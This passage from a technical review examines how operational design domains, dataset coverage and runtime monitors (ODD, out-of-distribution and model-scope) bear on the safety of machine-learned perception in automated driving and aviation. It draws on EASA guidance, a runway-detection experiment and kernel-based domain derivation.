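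For the example car, the list might include sun height and road surface. The count of images with both low sun and a wet surface would then be zero, and the team would know what to record. The method fails if nobody lists sun height or if the team counts each attribute separately. Mattioli and colleagues ask for an exhaustive list of attributes, and their account doesn't include a trial of the method on a dataset. Abrecht and colleagues consider such a list practically impossible to obtain.

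A dataset specification does little to improve the labels. In *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025) propose that carmakers and annotators first agree on a card that records, among other things, the operating conditions and a sampling plan, and then write separate rules for standard cases, edge cases and exceptions, such as scenes outside the ODD. A rule for pedestrians half hidden by glare could prevent annotators from labelling the same pedestrian in three different ways, if someone anticipates the glare. The researchers tried the scheme on one automotive perception case and compared it with 18 known types of annotation error. They conclude that it addresses causes of those errors, but this preliminary evaluation did not show how many errors it would prevent.

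Rabe's 2026 doctoral proposal, *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, links individual data points to the ODD. It represents the ODD as a set of scenarios, each combining the vehicle's possible motion, the possible motions of other road users and a description of the environment. Logical constraints remove combinations that make no sense, such as a car crossing a motorway. A "support function" then assigns to each scenario *s* the set of data points *D*(*s*) that show it.

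Engineers can use the function to check three properties:

- **Completeness** concerns whether the data cover the ODD. At a minimum, *D*(*s*) should not be empty for any scenario.
- **Sufficient support** means that every *D*(*s*) contains at least some chosen number of data points.
- **Support distribution** concerns whether the data represent the ODD without bias, for instance whether midday scenes crowd out all the others.

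A team can follow the links from the ODD to the dataset to find scenarios with too little data, then record more. It can follow them back to find and remove images that belong to no permitted scenario, which would catch the dusk images that inflate the example detector's average score. When the ODD changes, the links should also help the team find the affected images.

The scheme would catch the low sun only if it divided the environment finely enough. Rabe's example of an environmental attribute is a minimum illumination of 500 lux. A wet road in low sun can easily exceed that, so if illumination were the only description of light, midday images could fill the scenario and hide the lack of low-sun images. Counting images also cannot reveal failures on familiar ones, such as the pedestrian in a grey coat in front of a grey wall.

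Removing images from outside the ODD also carries a risk, because they may help a network learn to recognise pedestrians inside it. Rabe's abstract describes a large reduction in data that preserves performance, but the proposal reports no measurements. It lists trials on the public driving datasets KITTI, Cityscapes and nuScenes among the next steps.

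## Runway detection: testing a dataset and three monitors against a written domain

Rabe's trials on driving datasets are still to come, but aviation researchers have already compared a dataset with a written domain, image by image. Dario and colleagues removed the images outside the domain from a public runway collection, trained a detector on the rest, and tested three monitors for deciding during operation when to reject its output. The aviation regulator ties the domain to the training data more closely than the car standards do.

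### What European aviation guidance asks for

In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which covers systems that assist people or share tasks with them. EASA defines two domains, while the car standards define one. The operational domain (OD) contains the operating conditions of the whole system, such as a landing aid. For the ODD, EASA applies SAE's definition almost word for word to the machine-learned component inside that system.

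An ODD in this sense can include parameters of the camera image, such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. For the example car, the OD would permit daylight and light rain, and the detector's ODD would add limits on the image. EASA asks developers to trace the component's parameters to the system's wherever the two correspond. The component's limits may be tighter, for instance on weather, if the model performs well enough only in part of the OD. An engineer can then compare the two to find conditions that the OD permits but the component's ODD doesn't cover.

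EASA's ODD specifies both the range of each parameter and its distribution, meaning how often each value occurs. In the running example, a dataset recorded entirely around midday would stay within the range "daylight" but would not match a distribution in which a fifth of all driving takes place in low sun.

The training, validation and test data must then be complete and representative with respect to the ODD. One method EASA suggests for checking completeness is to divide each parameter's range into intervals, which turns the domain into a grid of cells, and count the data points in each. To check representativeness, developers can use statistical tests to compare the data with the expected distribution. EASA concedes that reliable information about that distribution is hard to get, that most assessments need extensive expert judgement, and that nobody can codify every possible image background.

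In service, the system should monitor whether its inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution, and whether its outputs stay within set limits of performance and confidence. EASA describes the ODD boundaries as those "in which the AI/ML constituent performance is guaranteed". This guarantee is the coverage assumption, which EASA says the developer has to establish.

Establishing it by proof is out of reach for most neural networks. EASA asks developers for a bound on the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error rate in development and in operation. One classical bound holds with probability at least 1 − *δ*:

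*gap* < √((*d* × ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/*δ*)) / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of training examples and *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns the type of model can fit. If *d* is one million, keeping the gap below 5 percentage points takes about 3.5 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose to use and points to bounds calculated from test results instead. Both kinds of bound hold only if operational data come from the same distribution as the development data, so neither covers parts of the ODD missing from the development data.

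None of this is binding yet. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, lists two later documents: proposed specifications for trustworthy AI from November 2025, and a proposed third issue of the concept paper from June 2026. According to EASA's announcement, the third issue extends the guidance to advanced automation, including operations with no person present. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period on the specifications had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal is to adapt the specifications to individual areas of aviation.

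### Sorting data by their place in the domain

A component in service will receive some data that its domain describes wrongly. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, name the ways this can happen. Their paper came from a joint effort by SAE and EUROCAE, a European standards body, to write a standard for machine learning in aviation. EASA's glossary contains nearly the same categories.

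Their example is a component used during takeoff. Its domain has two parameters, altitude and Mach number (airspeed divided by the speed of sound). The component has to work from 1,300 feet below sea level up to 15,000 feet, but there is too little takeoff data from below sea level to train on. The engineers therefore give the model inside the component a smaller domain, from sea level to 15,000 feet and from Mach 0 to 0.4.

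| Category | Meaning | Example for the takeoff model |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correctly inside the domain | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | On the boundary, with one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination that can occur | Mach 0.4 at sea level |
| Infeasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination that cannot occur and is outside the domain | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft, where there are no runways |
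| Outlier | Outside the domain | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft |
| Inlier | Inside the domain only because of a data error | The same point after a scaling error turns 20,000 ft into 2,000 ft |
| Novelty | Inside the domain as written, but outside it if the domain had a missing parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft, in air warmer than the model's designers assumed |

This is a novelty because the domain does not include air temperature. The aircraft is at a permitted speed and altitude, but the model responds as if the aircraft were flying at Mach 0.225. In the car example, low sun on a wet road is a novelty if the team would have excluded it after adding sun height to the ODD.

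Kaakai and colleagues warn that runtime monitoring may not detect novelties. A monitor that checks only the listed parameters misses a novelty in any other feature, and engineers would have listed that feature if they could detect it during operation. Sometimes a model output outside the plausible range reveals the problem. Otherwise, the main defence is to identify the parameters thoroughly during development.

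An outlier can also reveal a mistake in the domain. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff. If the component is supposed to serve them, the domain's upper speed limit is too low, and the team should raise it to perhaps Mach 0.5. A domain monitor would at least raise an alarm, which gives the team a chance to notice the mistake.

### Comparing runway images with a landing cone

Dario and colleagues studied vision-based landing, in which software works out an aircraft's position from where the runway appears in a camera image. They tested only the step of finding the runway. Their images came from LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), a dataset that Ducoffe and colleagues released in 2023. Its training set consists of 12,212 synthetic images made with Google Earth Studio.

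For the domain, they followed Cappi and colleagues, who in 2024 had used the same dataset to show how engineers can refine a system's ODD into requirements on images. The ODD has four clauses:

1. The runway has distinctive markings, such as a centreline.
2. The aircraft is inside the landing cone of exactly one runway.
3. The runway is fully visible in the image.
4. It is clear daylight, without fog, rain or other adverse weather.

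The landing cone sets ranges for six numbers. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway (about 150 metres to 5.6 kilometres), on a path that descends to it at 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and is within 4 degrees of the centreline on either side. Roll and yaw must be within 10 degrees of zero, and pitch between 0 and −8 degrees. At 3 nautical miles, the aircraft must therefore be roughly 210 to 370 metres up and within about 390 metres of the centreline.

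Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images, or 64 percent, were inside the cone. According to a footnote, this count treats the cone as the whole ODD. LARD records the aircraft's position and attitude for each image, along with the airport, the runway and an estimated time of day, but nothing about weather or lighting. Some of the 7,868 images could fail another clause, so 64 percent is an upper limit on the share that satisfies the full ODD.

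The mismatch shows that a dataset built for a task can differ substantially from the task's written domain, even when that domain is mostly numbers that software can check. Without the check, more than a third of the training images would have shown the runway from positions or angles that the ODD excludes. A test set drawn from the same collection could distort the average score, as the dusk images did for the example car.

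The planner, however, needs the data to cover the whole domain, and the 64 percent doesn't measure that. EASA's grid method gives a rough idea of the coverage. Splitting each of the six ranges into only five intervals produces 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, about twice the number of images inside the cone, so about half the cells would be empty even if no two images shared one. The grid also omits what the runway and its surroundings look like, and the 7,868 images show only 27 runways.

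Dario and colleagues removed the 4,344 images outside the cone. They split the rest by runway because images of the same runway are so alike that a random split would have put near-copies of the validation images in the training set. This left 6,410 images of 22 runways for training and 1,458 images of five others for validation. They did not train a second detector on the full collection, so the experiment does not show whether the removed images would have helped or harmed performance inside the cone.

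### The detector and its monitors

The detector was YOLOv5-n, a small version of a widely used network that finds objects in a single pass, which suits an aircraft's onboard computer. The researchers started with a pretrained version and trained it on the runway images for 20 epochs, or passes through the data.

A detector marks a runway by drawing a rectangle around it. Dario and colleagues scored each rectangle by dividing the area it shared with the correct rectangle by the total area the two covered. They required a ratio of 0.7, which is stricter than the 0.5 many studies accept. A rectangle of the right size fails if it is off to one side by more than about 18 percent of its width. They counted an image as wrong if the detector missed the runway or reported one where there was none.

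Three monitors decided whether to reject an image or its result. They ran in series, each examining something different.

- **The ODD monitor** compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the landing cone. On a real aircraft, these numbers would come from satellite positioning and motion sensors.
- **The out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor** measures four properties of the image: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. The researchers fitted a statistical distribution to each property over the training images and set limits near its ends, for example at 1 percent. The monitor rejects an image if any of the four values is beyond its limits.
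- **The model-scope monitor** uses the numbers in the network's last layer before the output, which form a vector for each runway that the detector reports. The researchers collected the vectors of correct detections in the training set, divided them into groups, and enclosed each group in a box that records the range of every number. The monitor rejects a detection whose vector lies outside all the boxes.

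Dario and colleagues classify monitors by whether they work before or after the detector runs. The ODD and OOD monitors work before it, and the model-scope monitor works after it. They count many published "out-of-distribution" methods as model-scope monitors because those methods examine the network's internal values, so an alarm may reflect either a strange image or the network's error on an ordinary one.

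All the monitors were graded on three measures that Guérin and colleagues proposed in 2022. **Safety gain** is the share of all images that the detector got wrong and the monitor rejected. **Residual hazard** is the share that the detector got wrong and the monitor accepted. **Availability cost** is the share that the detector got right and the monitor rejected. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the detector's error rate.

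### Results on clear images

The main test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that had not appeared in training or validation. The researchers did not filter this set, so it included images from outside the cone. Without a monitor, the detector was wrong on 20.2 percent of the images and found 78.1 percent of the runways. These figures are slightly inconsistent. Each image contained one runway, so missing 21.9 percent of the runways should have made at least 21.9 percent of the images wrong. The two figures may come from different confidence settings, and the difference is too small to change the comparison between monitors.

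The first three columns of figures below are from Dario and colleagues. The last two are calculated from those figures: safety gain divided by everything rejected, and residual hazard divided by everything accepted.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Wrong among rejected | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – | 20% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% | 20% |
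| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% | 20% |
| Model-scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% | 18% |
| ODD and OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 21% | 20% |
| ODD and model-scope | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27% | 18% |
| OOD and model-scope | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 26% | 18% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% | 18% |

Together, the monitors caught nearly half of the detector's errors. They also wrongly rejected images that the detector had handled correctly, and these made up 31 percent of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that the resulting availability is too low for safety-critical use.

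The calculated columns show that the three monitors together did only slightly better than random rejection. They rejected 41 percent of the images. Rejecting the same share at random would have caught 41 percent of the errors, a safety gain of 0.082. The actual gain was 0.097, a difference of about 30 images out of 2,212. The detector was still wrong on about 18 percent of the images that all three monitors accepted, compared with 20 percent when nothing was rejected.

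Most of the useful selection came from the model-scope monitor. On its own, it rejected about 1.7 correctly handled images for each error it caught. Adding the other two monitors caught more errors, but also rejected about 4.3 correctly handled images for each additional error caught.

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement one another, since their combined gain nearly matches the sum of the separate gains. This overstates the match. The separate gains add up to 0.127, while the combined gain is slightly less than the figure of about 0.102 expected if the monitors caught errors independently of each other. The monitors do find different errors, about as much as unrelated monitors would.

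### Whether the domain indicates reliability

The detector was wrong on about 22 percent (0.046 / (0.046 + 0.159)) of the roughly 450 images that the ODD monitor rejected, compared with 20 percent of the whole test set. In a sample of that size, a difference of 2 percentage points could easily be chance. For this detector, a planner could infer almost nothing about whether the output was right from knowing that the aircraft was inside the cone. The detector was wrong on 38 percent of the roughly 230 images that the model-scope monitor rejected, which is far enough above the base rate that chance is an unlikely explanation.

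The detector failed on about one in five images from inside the cone and handled most images from outside it correctly, even though the researchers had trained it only on images from inside. If domain membership were a good sign of reliability anywhere, it should have been here, where the training data match the domain by construction. The failures inside the cone matter more because the coverage assumption is a claim about permitted conditions. A planner that trusted every image recorded there would have acted on those wrong outputs.

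The experiment undermines the use of the ODD as a substitute for evidence about perception, but the ODD monitor can still be useful. The cone describes where a landing aircraft ought to be, and an aircraft outside it may have to break off the approach however well the detector works. The monitor's effect on availability depends on how often the aircraft leaves the cone. About a fifth of the test images were from outside it, probably a far larger share than on a normal approach, so the monitor would likely reduce availability less in service.

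The 20 percent also does not measure how often a landing system would fail. The researchers used only synthetic images, leaving out LARD's real footage so that they would not have to adapt the detector to it. They tested one small detector, and a larger network might well do better. A detection that fails the strict overlap test might still give a usable position, but they did not calculate how far a misplaced rectangle would shift the aircraft's estimated position.

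The monitors were deliberately simple, with one setting each. A better OOD monitor might, for instance, consider the four image properties together instead of one at a time. The tested monitor rejected 19 percent of the clear test images. Its limits cut off 1 percent at each end of the four properties, so it would reject at most 8 percent of images that resembled the training set. The 79 test runways apparently looked different from the 22 in training, which suggests that the training data did not represent runways in general.

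Dario and colleagues also graded each image separately, whereas a landing aircraft records a sequence. Software could bridge a few scattered rejected frames. Long runs of rejections would be harder to bridge, and the ODD monitor would tend to produce them because an aircraft outside the cone in one frame is usually still outside it in the next.

### Fog and noise

The fourth clause of the ODD excludes fog, but the ODD monitor checks only the cone. Dario and colleagues had no weather records to give it. Adding fog to the test images did not change the recorded position and attitude, so the monitor would accept the same 80 percent of images however thick the fog was.

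By Kaakai and colleagues' definitions, a fogged image is an outlier under the written ODD, which names fog, but a novelty for the monitor. The monitor's version of the domain has six parameters, and none concerns weather. A real aircraft could fill this gap with a visibility sensor or the airport's weather report. Without such an input, if the ODD monitor raises no alarm, that means only that the aircraft is in the right place.

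Fog was one of five kinds of corruption in a second experiment, alongside excess brightness, two kinds of blur and random pixel noise. The researchers applied each at three levels of severity to all 2,212 images and tested the OOD and model-scope monitors. These are some of the results:

| Corruption | Wrong without a monitor | OOD: safety gain | OOD: availability cost | Model-scope: safety gain | Model-scope: availability cost |
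|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 0.242 | 0.089 | 0.311 | 0.050 | 0.076 |
| Medium fog | 0.261 | 0.199 | 0.587 | 0.057 | 0.086 |
| Heavy fog | 0.293 | 0.281 | 0.666 | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| Light noise | 0.319 | 0.319 | 0.679 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Medium noise | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.037 | 0.146 |
| Heavy noise | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.184 | 0.047 | 0.085 |
| Medium frosted blur | 0.386 | 0.060 | 0.134 | 0.062 | 0.108 |

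In heavy fog, the OOD monitor rejected 95 percent of the images and missed almost none of the errors. In effect, it enforced the weather clause that the ODD monitor could not check, although it was given no information about fog. In light fog, it rejected only 40 percent of the images and missed more than half of the errors.

The detector itself still handled 71 percent of the images correctly in heavy fog. It would probably do worse in real fog. The test fog was a filter applied to finished images, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones and could completely hide a runway 5 kilometres away.

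The two monitors differed more on noisy images. The OOD monitor rejected nearly all of them at all three noise levels. At the heaviest level, the detector was wrong on 82 percent of the images, and the model-scope monitor caught only about 6 percent of those errors. The detector was also wrong less often on the few images that monitor rejected than on those it accepted (36 percent against 89 percent, by calculation).

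Dario and colleagues attribute the weakness to the monitor's close ties to the detector, which make it sensitive to whatever disturbs the detector. A more specific explanation would also fit. The model-scope monitor checks a vector for each runway the detector reports. If noise causes the detector to report no runway, the monitor has no vector to check and no basis for rejecting the image. The researchers do not separate missed runways from misplaced ones, so this remains a guess. If it is right, the monitor misses errors like the undetected pedestrian in the car example.

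The OOD monitor also failed to detect medium frosted blur, which resembles a view through frosted glass. This blur nearly doubled the detector's error rate to 39 percent, but the monitor rejected 19 percent of the blurred images, the same share as of the clear ones, presumably because the blur hardly changed the four properties the monitor measures.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Dario and colleagues took the distinction between OOD and model-scope monitoring from Guérin and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that detecting unfamiliar inputs differs from detecting errors. On their account, a monitor is meant to keep wrong outputs from reaching the rest of the system. Unfamiliarity is at best a rough proxy for error, as with the tram and the grey coat in the car example. Researchers should therefore grade a monitor by whether it rejects the inputs the model gets wrong, rather than by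 whether it rejects unusual ones.

How good the OOD monitor looks depends on what it is graded on detecting. It rejects 95 percent of the heavily fogged images, so it looks excellent as a fog detector. But the runway detector had handled seven in ten of those rejected images correctly, so the monitor looks wasteful as a way to catch errors. On clear images, errors were barely more common among the images it rejected than among all images, as one would expect from Guérin and colleagues' argument.

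The noise results show that, although monitors should be judged by errors, a monitor built to recognise errors will not necessarily do best by that standard. Such a monitor learns what correct detections look like from the training data, so it can fail together with the detector when the images change. An OOD monitor uses no information about the detector, which is why it kept working when the detector failed. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend filtering out clearly abnormal images before using the model-scope monitor on the rest. They accept the large drawback on corrupted images because they expect such images to be rare.

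The written ODD gives a third way to grade the same rejections. It excludes fog, so every rejection of a fogged image was correct, whether or not the detector had found the runway. How much an unnecessary rejection matters also depends on what the aircraft does next. Five kilometres out, a pilot has time to take over or switch to another landing aid. At 150 metres from the runway, losing a correct position estimate could itself be dangerous, but the availability cost in these tests weights both rejections equally.

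## Deriving the domain from collected data

The runway experiment measured a detector against a domain that people had written. Safety researchers Ryan and McDermid argued in 2024 that such a domain is a poor guide to the conditions in which a neural network works. People describe conditions in terms of weather, roads and road users, but a network processes arrays of numbers, and its limits come from its training. They warned that developers who let the human description shape all their testing will gain false confidence and miss safety problems.

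A written description works for conventional equipment because engineers can build a part for a stated temperature range and check that range with a simple sensor, and because an operator understands the environment much as the designers did. Neither reason applies to a neural network. In Ryan and McDermid's example, the YOLOv5 detector labels street art on a building as a bus, an error that a tester working through a list of weather and road types would have no reason to look for. They also warn against assuming that fog or rain is hard for a network because it is hard for people. The runway detector results support this warning, since pixel noise harmed detection far more than simulated fog did.

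Ryan and McDermid propose that developers keep the human-written domain for designing and training the model, then probe the trained model to find its actual domain, which is close to its model scope. Safety engineers would examine each gap between the two and ask whether another part of the system could compensate. The team would retrain only if a gap posed a severe risk and nothing else could address it better, because retraining can move the gaps and force the team to repeat the safety analysis.

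Their paper describes no method for interrogating the model and no experiment. The approach would require translating the model's internal numbers into conditions that a safety analyst can use. They call this a substantial challenge and write that they are "unsure how feasible" the approach would be. The warning about false confidence holds even without the remedy, because the runway detector failed on about one in five images from inside its written domain.

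In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) trace the gaps in a model to either missing data or faulty learning. Examining the data can reveal a lack of images with low sun, but finding that the model fails on a grey coat requires examining the model.

### Building a domain from recorded points

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) presents a method from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) that draws a boundary around recorded conditions, so no expert has to write the ranges. This suits machine learning in one respect, since engineers often use machine learning because they cannot fully specify the conditions, as Dario and colleagues point out.

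Each record is a list of numbers, such as an altitude and a climb rate, that the team has labelled as inside or outside the domain. The method then has five steps:

1. Set some of the inside records aside for calibration. Merge any others that are too close together for the recording equipment to distinguish. The remaining records are the **anchor points**.
2. Place a **kernel** around each anchor, a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. For a single parameter, the kernel around anchor *xᵢ* is *αᵢ*(*x*) = exp(−(*x* − *xᵢ*)² / 2*w*²), where *w* is its width.
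3. Combine the kernels into one membership value, *α*(*x*) = 1 − ∏(1 − *αᵢ*(*x*)). The result stays between 0 and 1, and several moderately close anchors can produce a high value together.
4. Find the known outside point with the highest membership value and shrink the kernel that contributes most to it. Repeat until every known outside point is below a chosen limit.
5. Use the records set aside in step 1 to choose a threshold. A condition belongs to the domain if its membership value reaches the threshold.

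Suppose a team has recorded a system at air temperatures of 0 and 10 °C and gives both kernels a width of 2 °C. At 5 °C, each kernel gives exp(−25/8) = 0.044, and the combined value is 1 − (1 − 0.044)² = 0.086. With a threshold of 0.5, 5 °C is outside the domain, although a range written as "0 to 10 °C" would include it. The derived domain consists of two intervals, from about −2.4 to 2.4 °C and from 7.6 to 12.4 °C, so it includes −2 °C, which the written range excludes.

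Suppose the team knows that 2 °C is outside the domain and wants its membership value, currently 0.61, to be at most 0.1. If each round of shrinking halves *w*² for the kernel at 0, three rounds lower the value to 0.02. The stretch around 0 then runs only from −0.8 to 0.8 °C, so the correction also removes −2 °C, on the other side of the anchor.

The threshold depends on what share of valid records the team is willing to reject. If the team sets aside 99 records and is willing to reject 10 percent, the threshold is the tenth-lowest membership value among those records. A new valid record from the same source then has at most a 10 percent chance of falling below the threshold. The calibration doesn't guarantee any limit on how often the domain accepts conditions that should be outside it.

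The example fixed the widths by hand, but the method calculates them from the spacing of the anchors. Leaving out a small lower limit, the default rule for one parameter is

*w*² = ln(*N*) × *m*² × exp(−*d*/*m*)

where *N* is the number of anchors, *m* is the median distance from an anchor to its nearest neighbour, and *d* is that distance for the anchor in question. Isolated anchors get narrow kernels. With only the anchors at 0 and 10 °C, the rule gives a width of about 5 and a membership value of 0.85 at 5 °C, so the hole disappears. If the team had recorded at every whole degree from −10 to 0 and from 10 to 20, the width would be about 1.1 and the value at 5 °C about 0.00003. A gap thus shows up as a hole only if it is large compared with the usual spacing.

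### Tests on invented domains

Christensen and colleagues first tried the method on invented domains with known boundaries. They drew 1,000 anchors inside each domain and 100,000 test points from a larger box around it. They also tested standard one-class methods, which likewise learn a region only from examples inside it. The score below, where 1 is perfect, measures how well a method accepts inside points without accepting outside ones across all possible thresholds.

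| Domain | Kernel-based domain | Kernel density estimate | Gaussian mixture | Nearest-neighbour distance | One-class support vector machine | Isolation forest | Convex hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-plane | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.991 | 0.995 | 0.952 | 0.988 |
| Ring | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.991 | 0.817 | 0.918 | 0.901 |
| Two discs | 0.985 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.997 | 0.972 | 0.482 |
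| Banana shape | 0.970 | 0.986 | 0.983 | 0.970 | 0.337 | 0.821 | 0.332 |
| Five parameters | 0.856 | 0.692 | 0.882 | 0.854 | 0.868 | 0.675 | 0.632 |

The convex hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the anchors. It does badly on the two discs and the banana shape because it includes empty space, as the written temperature range did. The kernel-based domain avoids this, but it does not score best on any of the five shapes, and its scores are within 0.002 of those for plain nearest-neighbour distance.

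The researchers emphasise properties that would help a certification authority, rather than claiming to estimate density better than the alternatives. One such property is that the order of the records does not affect the resulting domain. Nearest-neighbour distance has that property too, and a team could calibrate a threshold for it in the same way. The clearest addition is the treatment of points known to lie outside the domain. In all 72 configurations tested, the shrinking brought every such point below its limit, while excluding at most 5 percent of the valid test points that the domain had previously accepted.

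The choice of threshold matters more as the number of parameters grows. With five parameters and a fixed threshold of 0.5, the derived domain wrongly accepted 86 percent of outside points, because many distant kernels added up to a high value. In tests on the half-plane, the ring and the five-parameter domain, thresholds calibrated with a 10 percent budget rejected 9.9 to 10.4 percent of valid points. Across budgets of 1, 5 and 10 percent, the calibrated domains rejected at least 93.6 percent of outside points.

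### Aircraft collision avoidance

The real-world test used data from experimental neural networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. One network advises climbing or descending, and the other advises turning. The vertical system's data provided 622,110 anchors with four varying parameters: relative altitude, the aircraft's own vertical speed, the time until the two aircraft are closest, and the previous advice. The horizontal system's data provided 385,925 anchors with seven parameters. Both systems already had written domains, which gave only a range or a set of permitted values for each parameter.

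For each system, Christensen and colleagues created a million validation points, half drawn uniformly from slightly widened ranges and half placed close to randomly chosen anchors. With a 10 percent rejection budget, more than 99 percent of the points that the derived domain accepted were inside the written domain. But it accepted only 59 percent of the points inside the vertical system's written domain and 46 percent of those inside the horizontal system's. The researchers attribute the shortfall to the recordings, which contain no data from large parts of the written domains.

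The 99 percent is less impressive than it looks because the written domains have no holes, so a region that stays close to recordings made inside them will rarely extend outside them. The 59 percent may also overstate how much the recordings cover. In the vertical test, 78.9 percent of validation points were inside the written domain. The half of the validation points placed near anchors would account for about 63 percent of the points inside (0.5 / 0.789), and the derived domain accepted 63.3 percent at the loosest threshold. It may therefore have accepted almost no points other than those placed near its own anchors.

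Another experiment tested whether the method finds holes. The researchers excluded all vertical encounters in which the aircraft were within 300 feet of each other in altitude and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach, then tested held-out points from that region. The convex hull accepted 54.7 percent of them, while the kernel-based domain accepted 4.2 percent without any examples of outside points. Labelling the region's records as outside reduced the kernel-based domain's rate to 0.55 percent. This is good evidence that the method finds holes, though the excluded region is artificial, since a collision-avoidance system has to work in exactly those encounters.

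### Recorded parameters and pixels

Collision avoidance is a favourable case because the networks take the recorded parameters as inputs, so a gap in the records is also a gap in the inputs they have received. The correspondence is less direct for a camera network, which receives pixels, while the records describe the scene.

Suppose the example car's team derives a domain from rain rate and brightness. A wet road in low sun can have the same two values as a wet road at midday, so the glare lies right next to an anchor even if no image shows glare. Such glare is a novelty in Kaakai and colleagues' sense. The kernel method cannot supply the missing parameter.

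Using pixels as parameters would not solve the problem. A one-megapixel colour image contains three million numbers, whereas the synthetic tests used at most twelve parameters, and the fixed threshold was already unreliable at five. Distance between pixel values is also a poor measure of what matters on the road, because moving the camera slightly changes most of the pixels, while a distant pedestrian changes only a few.

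Even numerical parameters can produce misleading distances. In the horizontal system, bearings of −179 and 179 degrees point in almost the same direction, but the kernel treats them as 358 degrees apart. Christensen and colleagues disclose this simplification.

### Whether the model was right there

The method never runs the model. The pedestrian in the grey coat, whom the example detector misses on familiar data, would be deep inside the derived domain. The researchers acknowledge that the domain reflects where data are dense and that unsafe conditions in the records remain inside it. They respond that developers must establish safety within the domain separately, for instance under ISO 21448, and that the derived domain is only one piece of evidence in a larger safety case. This is reasonable for certification, but it leaves the coverage assumption untested.

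*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) instead derives a domain from a detector's successes and failures. The researchers ran a pretrained YOLOv5 detector on labelled road images from the BDD100k dataset and recorded where it missed objects. An algorithm then sorted the images into ten groups by weather, road type, time of day and image properties such as contrast. It associated eight of the groups with reliable detection, and the researchers turned those eight into an ODD in the ISO format.

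The resulting document permits snow but excludes some overcast daytime scenes on city streets, based on their brightness, contrast and clearness. A person would be unlikely to write such a rule, which supports Ryan and McDermid's view that human and machine difficulties differ. The document also leaves out rain, although neither excluded group was typically rainy. Apparently no group was, so the omission may reflect the images more than the detector's performance.

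The detector was still far from reliable inside this domain. Salvi and colleagues' monitor results imply that it missed at least one object in roughly 40 to 47 percent of the domain's validation images. Most of those misses would not have caused a crash, since the misses the researchers counted as hazardous, which involved a stopped car ahead, occurred in only about half a percent of images. The monitor they derived from the same groups caught none of the hazardous misses. The groups describe average behaviour under broad conditions, so they are too coarse to identify individual failures.

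Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, automate more of this analysis. A general-purpose image model labels each picture along dimensions that safety experts have chosen, and a search then finds combinations of labels on which the tested network performs badly. The method found such weaknesses in several publicly available networks. It avoids Ryan and McDermid's translation problem because people can understand the dimensions from the start, but it can miss a weakness that depends on something the experts did not list.

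### Gaps that become boundaries

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), another DLR team with several of the same members, work in the opposite order in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*. They start from written ranges for the vertical collision-avoidance system and divide them into cells. They remove combinations that are physically impossible or irrelevant to safety, which cuts the number of cells by about 60 percent. They then check whether each remaining cell contains at least one of 1.97 million recorded states. Engineers run new scenarios to fill the empty cells until none are left. Stefani and colleagues caution that a covered cell does not show that the system behaved correctly in it.

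In this process, the team has to address an empty cell, whereas a derived domain leaves it outside the boundary, whether its conditions cannot occur or nobody recorded them. If the example car's team had measured sun height but never recorded a wet road in low sun, the derived domain would exclude that combination. The exclusion would accurately reflect the evidence, and a car able to measure sun height could act on it. But a reader might mistake it for a design decision, and testers who selected scenarios from the domain would never test the car on a wet road in low sun.

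Deriving the domain also makes EASA's completeness check circular. If the boundary follows the data, the data will fill the domain almost automatically, however little the team collected. The kernel method also ignores, by design, how often each value occurs, although EASA requires an ODD to specify this. A condition recorded once produces the same kind of anchor as one recorded a thousand times at the same point.

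Christensen and colleagues concede that the method excludes valid conditions missing from the data. They regard this as conservative because a sparsely recorded condition stays outside the domain until someone collects more evidence. Whether excluding a condition is safe in operation depends on what the system does outside its domain. A car that slows down and hands over control may be safe, but a collision-avoidance system that withholds advice in an unusual encounter may not be. The researchers have not tested how the method handles mislabelled records or conditions that change after development.

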